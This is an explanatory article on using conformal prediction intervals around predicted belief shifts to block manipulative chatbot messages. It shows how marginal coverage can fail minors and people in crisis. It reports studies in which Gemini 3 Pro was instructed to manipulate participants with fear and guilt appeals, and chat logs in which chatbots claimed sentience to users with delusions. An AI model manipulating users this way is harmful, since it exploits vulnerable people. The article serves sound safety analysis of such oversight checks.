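# Marginal and conditional coverage for vulnerable people when AI predicts human judgments

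## What does a coverage guarantee on a predicted human judgment promise?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that puts a range around a model's prediction, wide enough that the true value falls inside it with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and their collaborators developed it from the late 1990s on. It suits neural networks because it needs only a record of the model's errors on cases it never trained on. It doesn't require a theory of how the network works or assume that the data follow a particular distribution.

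A newer use of coverage guarantees is on judgment predictors, which are learned models, usually neural networks, that predict a person's belief, rating or choice after a given message or conversation. Large language models (LLMs, the models behind chatbots) change what people believe, and a developer who could forecast each message's effect could withhold those that would change beliefs too much. The developer could then cite the forecast's error rate in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy, as evidence that the system does not manipulate its users. That evidence may not apply to a fourteen-year-old, or to someone in the middle of a breakdown, depending on which people the error rate averages over.

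### The predictor and the approval rule

Predictors of this kind exist, at least as research prototypes. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5 argue with people recruited online, who rated their agreement with a proposition from 0 to 100 after each GPT-5 message. The researchers then built a simulated person who updates a small network of linked beliefs after every message. An LLM judge scored the simulator's conversations 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for the real conversations and about 65 for those in which an ordinary LLM simulated the person.

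Producing humanlike answers is easier than predicting a particular person's answers. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports results on the harder task for "digital twins", LLMs that imitate one real person using more than 500 of that person's past answers. The baseline twins reach 71.7% predictive accuracy, about 88% of the benchmark set by people answering the same questions twice. Belief data from Moore and colleagues suggest where some of the error might come from. Their participants fell into two clusters of similar size, one whose beliefs moved by about 4 points on average and one whose beliefs moved by about 44. A predictor that cannot distinguish the clusters could predict a change midway between those averages and be about 20 points off for nearly everyone.

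A developer can use the predictor to decide which messages the system may send. The predictor's input x consists of the person's features (age, earlier answers, the conversation so far) and the proposed message. Its output f(x) is the predicted belief shift, which is the difference between what the person believes after the interaction and what they would have believed without it, counted as positive in the direction the system is arguing for. The developer puts a prediction interval around f(x) and picks a tolerance τ, the largest acceptable shift. Under the approval rule, the system may send the message only if the whole interval lies below τ.

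Suppose for now that somebody can observe the true belief shift. (Nobody can, since nobody sees what the same person would have believed without the conversation, but the coverage problem is bad enough without that one.)

### How split conformal prediction sets the interval

The version that practitioners use most is split conformal prediction, so called because it splits the data between training and calibration. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give the general form. For belief shifts it goes like this:

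1. Train the predictor on one set of people, then freeze it.
2. Take n other people, the calibration set. Record the true shift Y for each of them.
3. Compute each person's error, |Y − f(x)|.
4. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one in position k = ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉, where α is the permitted miss rate and the brackets mean "round up". Call this error q.
5. For any new person and message, report the interval from f(x) − q to f(x) + q.

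Suppose the calibration set has 19 people, and their errors, in points on the belief scale, are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 15, 16, 18, 21, 24, 29 and 41. For 90% intervals, α is 0.10, so k = 0.9 × 20 = 18, and the 18th smallest error is 29. For 95% intervals, k = 19, and the 19th smallest error is 41. If the predictor predicts that a new message will move its reader by 4 points, the 90% interval runs from −25 to 33 and the 95% interval from −37 to 45. With a tolerance of 40 points, the approval rule allows the message at the 90% level and blocks it at the 95% level.

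A tolerance of 40 points is far too lax. With errors like these, a tolerance of 10 at the 90% level would let through only messages predicted to backfire by more than 19 points. The method is working properly here, because a poor predictor should get wide intervals that block messages. Very small calibration sets block every message. With 18 people and α = 0.05, the formula selects the 19th smallest of 18 errors, which doesn't exist, so the interval is by convention infinitely wide.

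The guarantee assumes only exchangeability, meaning that the calibration cases and the new case were equally likely to come in any order. If the 19 calibration errors and the new person's error are ranked together, the new error is equally likely to hold any of the 20 ranks, so it is the largest with probability 1/20. Otherwise it is no larger than the largest calibration error, 41, and the 95% interval contains the new person's judgment. The same reasoning works for any k. The new error is at most the k-th smallest calibration error exactly when it ranks among the k smallest of all n+1 errors, which has probability k/(n+1) if there are no ties. Since k was chosen to make that probability at least 1−α, coverage meets the target, and it exceeds it by at most 1/(n+1).

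This argument doesn't depend on how good the predictor is. The guarantee also holds if the developer replaces the plain error with a more refined measure. For example, the developer could divide the error by the predictor's estimate of how hard the person is to predict, so that some people get wider intervals than others.

The guarantee depends heavily on exchangeability, though. Moore and colleagues recruited English speakers in the United States from Prolific, a panel of paid research participants. If a company calibrated on such a panel and then deployed to teenagers late at night, the theorem would not apply. The predictor must also not have been trained on the calibration participants, because it would then look more accurate on them than it is on new people.

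The 95% is also an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, but the developer draws only one. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the distribution of the coverage that a single calibration set provides for future users, assuming independent draws. In the example with 19 people and α = 0.05, there is about a 13.5% chance that true coverage is below 90%. With 999 people, the standard deviation of the coverage falls to about 0.7 percentage points, so it matters little which calibration set the developer draws.

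### Three kinds of coverage

"The interval holds with probability 95%" can mean several things, depending on what stays fixed and what varies. C(X) denotes the interval that a person with features X receives.

| Kind of coverage | Formal requirement | Whom the 1−α averages over |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | P(Y is in C(X)) ≥ 1−α | Everyone in the population |
| Group-conditional | P(Y is in C(X), given that X is in G) ≥ 1−α for every group G named in advance | The members of each named group, taken separately |
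| Conditional | P(Y is in C(X), given that X = x) ≥ 1−α for almost every x | Only people with exactly the features x |

Split conformal prediction guarantees marginal coverage, which is weaker than conditional coverage. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. Under marginal coverage, the ranges are right for 95% of patients overall, but they could be right for 0% of patients under 25 if they are right often enough for older patients. Conditional coverage would require them to be right for 95% of patients at every age. A patient would naturally assume the doctor is offering conditional coverage, but no method can provide it with usefully narrow intervals without making assumptions about the data.

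Even conditional coverage conditions only on the recorded features, x. Two users with the same age, history and conversation so far have the same x, even if their lives differ in ways that aren't recorded.

Some published papers confuse marginal with conditional coverage. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, found applied papers that describe split conformal intervals as "personalized" or "individualized" measures of uncertainty. The intervals differ from person to person because they are centered on different predictions, but the 95% guarantee holds on average across people, not for each person's interval.

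### How 95% can mean zero

Take a service whose users are 96% ordinary adults, 3% minors and 1% people in acute distress. These shares are invented for the sake of the arithmetic. Marginal coverage is the average of the three groups' coverage rates, weighted by their shares:

0.96 × (adults) + 0.03 × (minors) + 0.01 × (distressed users).

If coverage were zero for both small groups, total coverage would still be 95% as long as the adults' coverage was 0.95/0.96, or about 98.96%. So a developer can truthfully report 95% coverage while every interval for a minor or a distressed user is wrong. With a million users, those two groups would include 40,000 people.

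This could happen without anyone cheating. Suppose the calibration set has 1,000 people who mirror the user base: 960 adults, 30 minors and 10 people in distress. At α = 0.05, the method uses the 951st smallest error as its cutoff, which leaves 49 errors above it. If the predictor learned mostly from adults and does badly on everyone else, the 40 largest errors may well belong to the 40 people in the small groups. The errors above the cutoff would then come from all 40 of them and only 9 adults. The cutoff is still correct for the population as a whole, so an auditor who checks only overall coverage on fresh users will find about 95% and approve the method.

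This is the worst case, and the arithmetic doesn't make it likely. If errors are distributed similarly in all three groups, a single cutoff will give each group close to 95% coverage, as Angelopoulos and colleagues point out. But the overall figure is the same in both cases. To tell them apart, we need to measure errors separately for minors and for distressed users, with enough data from each group to estimate its coverage reliably.

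### What the approval rule inherits

A miss does not always do harm. The person may have moved less than the interval allowed for, or the rule may have blocked the message anyway. What matters for manipulation is a harmful approval: the whole interval lay below τ, the system sent the message, and the person's true shift was τ or more. In that event the true shift lies above the top of the interval, so every harmful approval is a miss. It follows that

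P(harmful approval) ≤ P(miss) ≤ α.

This is a decent result for the population as a whole. At α = 0.05, at most 5% of proposed messages end in a harmful approval, no matter how bad the predictor is.

For a group G that makes up a share π of the population, the same reasoning gives much less. The harmful approvals that fall on members of G cannot outnumber all harmful approvals, so they amount to at most α of all cases. Members of G account for only π of all cases. Dividing one by the other,

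P(harmful approval, given membership of G) ≤ α/π.

For the adults in the example the bound is 0.05/0.96, or 5.2%. For a group with a 10% share it is 50%. At a share of 5% it reaches 100%, and from there down it is empty, since no probability exceeds 1 anyway. Minors and distressed users are both below that line. The developer can buy some protection for them by lowering α for everybody:

| Group (share) | Bound at α = 5% | Bound at α = 1% | Bound at α = 0.1% |
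|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adults (96%) | 5.2% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Minors (3%) | none | 33% | 3.3% |
| Distressed users (1%) | none | none | 10% |

Barber and colleagues use this step in reverse. Securing 95% coverage in any group with a share of at least 10% means running the ordinary method with α = 0.05 × 0.10, which gives everyone 99.5% intervals. They call this solution unsatisfactory because the intervals become so wide, and the problem grows quickly as groups get smaller. Securing 95% coverage for a 1% group this way takes 99.95% intervals, which are finite only with at least 1,999 calibration people. With exactly 1,999, the largest error in the calibration set determines the width. On a belief scale with only 100 points, an approval rule built on that error might never approve anything.

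An easier improvement is possible because only shifts above the interval can do harm. An exercise in the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues sets the two ends of the interval separately, allowing a miss rate of α/2 on each side. The rate of harmful approvals is then at most α/2 overall and α/(2π) within a group whose population share is π. At α = 0.05, minors go from having no useful bound to a bound of 83%, which hardly protects them, and distressed users still have no protection.

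The division by π also applies to groups not defined by vulnerability, such as approved messages, which are a subset of all proposed messages. If a rule approves only one message in ten, half of the approved messages could be harmful even when harmful approvals make up only 5% of all proposals. Marginal coverage therefore does not justify the claim, in a safety case, that at most 5% of the messages a system sends are manipulative.

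### Intervals on ratings and survey answers so far

The research from 2025 and 2026 includes no deployed approval rule of this kind, but researchers have begun to put conformal intervals on related quantities: ratings, grades, poll results and outcomes in experiments. These intervals are often meant to contain something other than one person's response.

Most work on ratings concerns LLM judges, models that grade texts in place of human raters. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine conformal methods on such grades. In its summarization data, the "true" rating is the mean of three human ratings, so the interval is for their average and doesn't show whether one rater disagreed with the other two. On one set of about 200 written-reasoning examples, rated from 1 to 5, one method covered 96.7% of the true ratings, but its intervals had an average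 width of 3.82 on a scale only 4 wide, so they ruled out very little. Another method covered just 69%. Random halves of one data set are exchangeable by construction, so a shortfall that large probably comes from the implementation rather than chance.

*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) found the same tension between validity and usefulness. Coverage met its target for all 16 combinations of judge and criterion, but for fluency and consistency the prediction sets contained on average between 4.47 and 4.99 of the five possible grades. A set that includes nearly every grade will rarely miss the human one. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) combines intervals from several LLM judges, and *Beyond the Score* (2025) produces the equivalent of a single judge's interval for essay marks. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) studies judges that also see images and calibrates separately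 for each type of task, which gives group-conditional coverage for types of task but not for types of people.

Most work on surveys estimates figures for populations. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, turn simulated answers into an interval for a population figure, such as the share of students who can solve a test question, and their guarantee averages over questions. Wu, Han and Ren (2025), in *What AI Speaks for Your Community*, polled 1,000 simulated residents of a county about a proposed data centre. They described a conformal step that would tie the results to real polls, but didn't have the money to carry it out. Neither interval, even if perfect, would show what an individual resident or student thinks.

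A few papers make predictions or compute scores for individual people. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026), on content moderation, computes a conformal score for each combination of model, individual annotator and item. It uses the scores to measure how far the model diverges from that annotator, not to guarantee the annotator coverage. Lee, Jung and Hong (2026), in *Predicting Current Outcomes From Historical Survey Data With Weighted Conformal Prediction*, predict an individual's cholesterol from older waves of a US health survey. They define validity for the population and validity within each demographic subgroup as separate requirements, a distinction that also matters for predicting opinions.

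The closest method to a belief-shift interval comes from political science. *Conformal Inference for Experimental Attrition in Social Science Research* (Song, 2026) builds intervals for a treatment's effect on individual participants, including those who dropped out before their response was measured. The coverage holds on average over participants. The guarantee also requires that, among participants with the same recorded features and treatment, dropping out is unrelated to how they would have responded. This condition would fail in a persuasion experiment if people quit because the conversation upset them, unless the recorded features already captured how upset they were likely to get.

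## Who is vulnerable, and are their judgments harder to predict?

In the invented service above, minors made up 3% of users and people in acute distress 1%. On ChatGPT the share of minors is probably larger, and the shares of people in crisis are much smaller. The smaller a group is, the further its coverage can fall without noticeably changing the average. Whether coverage does fall depends on how well the predictor works for the group's members. The judgments of easily persuaded people are not always hard to predict.

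### How many people are concerned

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week in October 2025, about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. About 100 million ChatGPT users a week are under 18, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report.

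ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users in early 2026, according to an OpenAI figure cited in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026). The table below uses this figure to convert these estimates into group shares, then applies the bound α/π on harmful approvals. It assumes that the October rates still held and that each group receives messages in proportion to its size.

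| Group | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Bound at α = 5% | Bound at α = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | about 11% | 100 million | 45% | 0.9% |
| Indicators of suicidal planning | 0.15% | 1.35 million | none | 67% |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.35 million | none | 67% |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 630,000 | none | none |

The guarantee for minors is stronger here than in the invented example because there are so many of them. A developer who reduced α to 0.1% could give them a worthwhile guarantee, if the intervals were still narrow enough for any messages to be approved. The developer still couldn't guarantee anything for the 630,000 people in the last row. A random calibration set of 1,000 users has about a 50% chance of including none of them.

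The shares are even smaller if the developer counts messages instead of people. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show signs of psychosis or mania. An approval rule decides message by message, so a marginal guarantee limits the error rate on those messages only if α is below 0.01%.

All of these estimates are rough. OpenAI notes that some users fall into more than one category, so the rates can't be added together, and that the numbers may change materially as its methods improve. It also accepts some false positives to find enough of the real cases. When a condition is rare, even a low false positive rate can greatly inflate the estimate. For example, if 300 people in a million show signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that finds 240 of them and wrongly flags 460 of the rest (fewer than one in 2,000) will count 700 people, or 0.07%. The published rate would be more than twice the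 true rate, and about two-thirds of the flagged users would have no such signs.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) gives some direct evidence of how often automated labels of this kind are wrong. The researchers had an LLM label the messages of people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, then checked the most sensitive labels by hand. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages that the LLM had marked as suicidal, but only 82 of the 133 it had marked as violent. False alarms would probably make up a larger share of flagged messages in ordinary traffic, where real cases are much rarer than in these logs.

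A weekly rate also doesn't determine how many people are affected over a longer period. The yearly share would be 0.15% if the same users had suicidal conversations every week, but 52 times as large, or 7.8%, if they were different users each week. The true share is somewhere in between, and OpenAI's figures don't show where. People who reason unusually are even harder to count because no single test or diagnosis defines them.

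### Traits and passing states

Psychologists call a lasting feature of a person a trait and a passing condition a state. Here, traits include age and a habit of thinking things through, and states include panic, mania and being unsure about the question under discussion. The difference matters for prediction intervals because a developer can record a trait once and reuse it. States change between conversations, and sometimes during one, so the predictor has to infer them from the conversation.

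*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether susceptibility to persuasion is a measurable trait. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an LLM adviser, which argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned it, right or wrong. In three of the four experiments, participants also filled in a questionnaire, the Susceptibility to Persuasion scale.

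Within single experiments, the scale was only weakly and inconsistently related to who changed their mind. When the researchers pooled the three experiments and controlled for initial confidence and other factors, the adviser's success rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for each standard deviation on the scale. One standard deviation is roughly the distance between an average participant and one who scores higher than 84% of the others.

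The trait seems to be real, but knowing it would hardly help predict people's judgments. The pooled analysis of changes in confidence gives a t-statistic of 2.77 with 612 degrees of freedom. By the usual conversion, t²/(t² + 612), the score explains about 1.2% of the variation that the other variables leave unexplained. If errors followed a bell curve, knowing every user's score would make the intervals about 0.6% narrower.

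The scale might explain more in a more varied population. The first experiment used 123 psychology undergraduates with an average age of 21.6, and a trait can't explain much among people who barely differ in it.

The scale's link to persuasion came mostly from one component, "need for cognition", which is a disposition to enjoy effortful thinking. People who scored higher on it were harder to persuade. Participants who rated themselves as more experienced in physics, logic or probability started out more accurate and more confident in those subjects, but the adviser changed their minds about as often as anyone else's. These results therefore don't support developers treating educated or knowledgeable users as safe.

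Circumstances had larger effects than the trait. Among participants who had started with the right answer, Jones and colleagues estimate that the adviser succeeded 82% of the time with those who were 50% confident and 60% of the time with those who were 90% confident. In the third experiment, some participants talked to an adviser that had argued for the wrong answer four times in a row. The adviser succeeded in the fifth conversation 21% of the time if the researchers had revealed the correct answer after each conversation, and 48% of the time if they hadn't. On the pooled estimate, producing a gap that large would take a difference of about seven standard deviations on the susceptibility scale.

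These were factual puzzles with little at stake, so the percentages may not carry over to beliefs about oneself or one's family. The feedback result is still worrying for isolated people, because they have fewer friends to tell them that the chatbot is wrong.

### Differences between subjects and countries

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, suggests that susceptibility also depends on the subject of the conversation. It reports nine experiments run at Google DeepMind with 10,101 participants: 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India. The topics were public policy, investments and health supplements. Participants gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100, and then about two-thirds discussed the topic with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving their view in one direction.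 In half of those conversations, the researchers instructed it to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. The rest of the participants read cards with one-sided arguments instead.

The effects were largest for investments. Of the participants whose initial view opposed the model's goal, 65% switched sides after talking to the model given manipulative instructions, compared with 35% of those who read the cards. For health, the figures were 55% and 46%. For public policy, the model roughly doubled the odds of a switch. The gap in health was small partly because the cards were unusually persuasive on that topic, and participants also found the model more repetitive and less helpful.

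So a person's susceptibility varies by topic, and a developer couldn't measure it on investment questions and assume the same level for health. The predictor's errors may also differ between topics, in which case a calibration set from one topic wouldn't be exchangeable with users discussing another.

The differences between countries are harder to interpret. Indian participants differed from those in the United States or the United Kingdom in 22 of 24 pairwise comparisons, but they were not always more susceptible. In health and public policy, they strengthened their existing beliefs less often than the others but were more willing to commit money or take another concrete step. The country comparisons also include participants who only read cards, so they measure differences in how people responded to the experiment as a whole and don't isolate the AI's influence.

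Akbulut and colleagues recruited through crowd-working platforms, which normally admit only adults, and people in the middle of a breakdown are unlikely to take paid surveys. The researchers mention the exploitation of vulnerable populations as a topic for future work. King (2026) writes in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that Google DeepMind is still exploring how to test ethically in situations where people may be more susceptible, such as discussions of deeply held personal beliefs.

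A calibration set needs people whose true response to persuasive messages is known, but researchers can't ethically manipulate children or suicidal people to find out how they respond. Calibration data are therefore hardest to get for the groups that a bad prediction interval could harm most.

### People who report harm

Reports from people who came to harm fill part of this gap. Morrin and colleagues analyzed 185 accounts collected by the Human Line Project, a support group. Of these, 95 came from the people affected and 90 from relatives, partners or others who knew them. Clinicians judged that 102 of the accounts described delusional beliefs. Four of the second-hand accounts described a death by suicide.

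The people in these accounts had a median age of 35, and only 13 were under 18. About a third (32.4%) had an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, while 44.9% of the accounts suggested that this was the person's first episode of mental illness. If those accounts are right, a list of vulnerable users based on past diagnoses would have missed many of these people.

Both percentages are unreliable, though. The questionnaire for relatives and friends had no question about earlier diagnoses, which probably explains why these appear in 54.7% of first-hand accounts but only 8.9% of second-hand ones. The clinicians also often disagreed about what counted as a first episode. Their Cohen's kappa on that item was only 0.35 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) before a third rater settled the disputes.

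A vulnerable state can develop during use. Moore, Anthis and colleagues studied 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people. One began by writing fiction with the chatbot and ended up believing that it was a sentient version of one of the characters. A developer who recorded this user's features at the start would have seen somebody writing a story. Conversations tended to continue more than 50% longer after messages in which the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient than after other messages. This is a correlation, and a user who is already absorbed might prompt such messages.

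In the accounts that gave a duration, symptoms of these states lasted a median of four months. In that time, a system could detect that a user has changed, but the user could also have hundreds of conversations in which the old calibration no longer applies.

Neither study can show how common such harm is, or that chatbots caused it. People chose to report to the Human Line Project because they believed a chatbot had harmed them or someone close to them. For the chat logs, the researchers excluded any that showed no evidence of delusions, which is why all 19 users had delusional thoughts. Some of the logs came through the same support group, so the two samples may share participants. Minors make up 7% of the harm reports and about 11% of ChatGPT's users, but teenagers may be less likely to find the form or fill it in, so the lower share doesn't mean they are safer.

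### Easy to persuade or hard to predict

A vulnerable person, in the ordinary sense, is someone whom a message can easily sway or hurt. A prediction interval fails when a person's response is far from the predicted one, so vulnerable people are not necessarily harder to predict. For example, someone who agrees with everything the chatbot proposes is very vulnerable but perfectly predictable.

The results from Jones and colleagues contain an example. In conversations without feedback, the adviser changed the answers of 89% of participants on questions about which they had been unsure. On questions they had answered correctly and confidently, it succeeded 44% of the time. A predictor that always guessed "will change their answer" would be wrong about only 11% of the unsure group. For the confident group, the best constant guess is "will not change", and it would be wrong 44% of the time. So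 the more susceptible group was much easier to predict. (The two figures come from different experiments, so the comparison is loose.)

This only works if the predictor can identify which group a person belongs to. If it were trained on confident people and then applied to unsure ones, it would predict "will not change" and be wrong 89% of the time. Coverage depends on whether the training data include enough similar people and whether the predictor can identify them, rather than on how persuadable they are.

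### Predictors trained mostly on other people

Centaur (Binz and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most ambitious attempts to predict human behavior in general. It is Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, trained further on written transcripts of psychology experiments. The transcripts cover about 60,000 participants, 160 experiments and over 10 million choices (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025, *Not Even Wrong*). Centaur predicted participants' choices better than every specialized model its developers compared it with.

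Those 60,000 people are not a representative sample. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that it is strongly biased towards Western, educated and wealthy populations, and that their data mostly neglect individual differences such as age and personality. Also, none of the main categories of experiment is about resisting an argument. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) lists these categories as decision-making, memory, several kinds of learning, and games in which players find out by trial and error which option pays best.

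Centaur's critics mostly object to its developers' claim that the model is a step towards a unified theory of the mind. Orr and colleagues argue that it contains no mechanisms of thought, only statistical regularities, and that it could just as easily learn impossible behavior, such as memories that become easier to recall over time. They also point out that its developers hadn't given the text versions of the experiments to human participants. Centaur receives a text description of a task, whereas the human participants may have watched images and responded under time pressure, so comparisons between the model's responses and theirs are indirect.

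Da Pelo and colleagues focus on the two-step task, one of Centaur's successes. In this task, people make pairs of choices and learn which combinations lead to rewards. The researchers described the task to other language models without training them on it. Those models matched human choices about as well as Centaur did, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. It seems that a model can predict choices fairly well from the task's structure alone, since the rewards push most people towards similar behavior. A good average score is therefore weak evidence that the model can predict people who respond to the task differently.

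None of this threatens marginal coverage, which holds however poor the predictor is. The criticism matters for people who are unlike those in the training data. A theory that correctly described how fear affects judgment might say something useful about a frightened teenager even if no frightened teenagers had taken part in the experiments. A purely statistical predictor has to extrapolate, and nothing guarantees that the extrapolation is any good. (A mechanistic model could fail there too, if its parameters came from calm adults.)

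SimBench, a benchmark that scores language models on how closely they reproduce the answers of real populations, shows that they do worse when simulating particular demographic groups. That test used questions chosen because answers varied widely between groups, so the drop might be smaller on ordinary questions. Persuasion of vulnerable users probably resembles the questions in that test, because the worry is that these users respond differently from everyone else.

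Akbulut and colleagues used participants simulated by a language model, alongside real ones, to study how often a model tried to manipulate. They gave each simulated participant high or low expertise and high or low resistance, and they wrote in the prompt for the persona with low expertise and low resistance that it tends to accept the assistant's advice. This is a reasonable way to test a chatbot's behavior, but a developer without real data can't use it to learn how easily real people with little expertise give in, because whoever wrote the prompt has already decided how easily the persona does.

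When explicitly instructed to manipulate, the model also did so more often with simulated participants, using at least one manipulative technique in 64.5% of its replies to them, compared with 30.3% of its replies to real people. The researchers attribute this to differences in how real and simulated participants interact. They also note that they could prompt the model more aggressively in the simulations than would have been acceptable in a human study, which may account for some of the gap.

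A language model simulating a ten-year-old has to avoid using most of what it knows. Whenever it uses adult knowledge, the simulated child becomes harder to mislead than a real one, so an approval rule tuned on such children would be too permissive. The model could also produce differences between ages or genders that don't exist in real people, or understate real ones.

### Biased predictions and wider spreads

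A predictor can fail for a group in two ways. It can be biased, so that members of the group systematically move more, or less, than it predicts. Or it can be right on average while the group's responses are more widely spread around its predictions. Both failures lower coverage, but they differ in how much harm they allow and in what a developer can do about them.

Suppose the prediction errors for ordinary adults (the true belief shift minus the predicted one) follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 10 points. Ordinary adults make up nearly the whole calibration set, so the 95% interval extends 19.6 points either side of the prediction for everyone. The approval rule then allows a message with a predicted shift of zero, because the top of its interval, 19.6, is below the tolerance of 20 points. The last column below gives the probability that such a message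 moves the person by 20 points or more.

| Group (hypothetical) | Average error | Standard deviation | Coverage | Harmful approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | 0 | 10 | 95% | 2.3% |
| Moves more than predicted | +15 | 10 | 68% | 31% |
| Moves less than predicted | −15 | 10 | 68% | 0.02% |
| Wider spread | 0 | 20 | 67% | 16% |

The last three groups have almost the same coverage but very different rates of harm. An auditor who knew only that the intervals hold for 68% of minors couldn't tell whether the approval rule was dangerous for them or much too strict. The auditor would need to check the direction of the errors as well as their size.

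The two groups also need different remedies. For the group that moves more than predicted, the developer can add 15 points to every prediction, which restores 95% coverage without widening the intervals. Messages with a predicted shift of zero would then have a predicted shift of 15, and the rule would block them. No such correction exists for the group with the wider spread. Its intervals have to extend 39.2 points either side, so with a tolerance of 20 the rule would allow only messages predicted to backfire by more than 19 points. Recalibrating the same predictor won't narrow the spread, though better information about the group's members might.

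We do not know which row describes real minors or people in a mental health crisis. Jones and colleagues and Akbulut and colleagues measured how often people changed their minds, but did not measure how large a predictor's errors were for these groups. To settle the question, an audit would need the true and predicted responses of enough people in each group, with the sign of every error.

The same variation in judgments can also count as bias or as spread, depending on what the predictor knows. If a predictor can't distinguish the two clusters in the belief-tracing experiment described earlier, it has to treat them as a single group with a huge spread. Once it can distinguish them, it can use a separate average for each cluster, and the spread around each average is smaller.

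Temporary states create the same problem within one person. Suppose a user has 200 conversations with a chatbot in a year, 190 on ordinary days and 10 during a crisis. A typical message moves this user by about 5 points on ordinary days and about 40 during the crisis. The predictor doesn't detect the crisis and always gives an interval from −15 to 25. That interval is within the tolerance of 30 points, so the approval rule approves every message. The intervals are right for 95% of this user's conversations over the year, but wrong for all 10 during the crisis.

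## Why can no method guarantee coverage for every individual?

The user in the last example got valid intervals on ordinary days and wrong ones throughout the crisis. A developer could try to prevent this by recording features that indicate a crisis and requiring conditional coverage. But no method can guarantee conditional coverage with usefully narrow intervals unless it makes assumptions about the data.

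### The impossibility theorem

*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) and *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) prove versions of the same theorem about feature profiles that are not atoms. An atom is a profile that a positive fraction of the population shares exactly. For example, "14" is an atom if age in years is the only recorded feature, but there are no atoms if the features include a reaction time measured with unlimited precision, because no two people ever match.

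In Barber and colleagues' rephrasing of the theorem, if a method guarantees conditional coverage for every possible distribution of the data, then for every distribution the expected length of C(x) is infinite at almost every x that is not an atom. This expected length is an average over the samples of people whose data the developer might have collected.

Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026) show in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* that, on a bounded scale, a method that guarantees coverage of 1−α for every individual needs an average interval length of at least 1−α of the scale. For 95% coverage on a belief scale from 0 to 100, that is 95 points. A method that ignores the data can achieve this minimum. It reports the entire scale with probability 95% and an empty interval otherwise, so it has exactly 95% conditional coverage for everyone.

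Angelopoulos and colleagues give a form of the theorem in which the interval for any x contains any given response with probability at least 1−α. The largest possible belief shift is one such response, so at α = 0.05 the approval rule would block each message at least 95% of the time, however harmless.

Under the theorem, if the guarantee covers every population, the intervals are uninformative in every population without atoms. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that this rules out a method that gives narrow intervals in well-behaved populations and very wide ones only in strange populations.

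### Why the data can't rule out an exception

The proof by Angelopoulos and colleagues needs only a little arithmetic:

1. Pick a user with a profile x that nobody else shares, and pick any response y, such as a shift of 90 points.
2. Imagine a second population that is the same as the real one, except that one person in a billion has exactly the profile x and responds with y.
3. The method's guarantee covers every population, so it covers this one. Here everyone with profile x responds with y, so the interval for x must contain y with probability at least 95%.
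4. Suppose the developer has data from 1,000 people. If they came from the second population, the chance that they include even one of the added people is at most one in a million. Without any of the added people, the data look just like data from the real population, and the method produces the same interval.
5. So in the real population, too, the interval for x contains y with probability at least 95%, minus one in a million. The added group could have been as small as we like, so the correction vanishes.
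6. The response y was arbitrary. An interval that contains each point of a 100-point scale with probability 95% is at least 95 points long on average.

Tibshirani and colleagues prove their version by changing only how people with the single profile x respond, without adding anyone. A random sample has zero probability of including such a person, so the change doesn't affect the data. They treat leaving a response out of the interval as rejecting the hypothesis that the user would respond that way. No statistical test can do this reliably when the data are the same whether or not the hypothesis is true.

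The proof holds even if no real user has the strange response, as long as the data can't rule out such a user. More data doesn't help, because for any sample size an added group can be small enough to go undetected. A better predictor doesn't help either.

The theorem limits what a method can guarantee, but a method might still have good conditional coverage in practice, for example if errors are distributed similarly for every kind of user. The developer can't tell from the data whether it does without assuming something about the users the data leaves out.

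### How many people the average can fail

Marginal coverage does limit how many people can have intervals that often miss. Colombo (2026) derives this limit from Markov's inequality in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*. Define a person's miss rate as the rate for people with the same recorded features. If the average miss rate is at most α, at most a share δ of people can have a miss rate above α/δ. At α = 0.05, no more than a quarter of people can have a miss rate above 20%, and no more than a tenth can have one above 50%.

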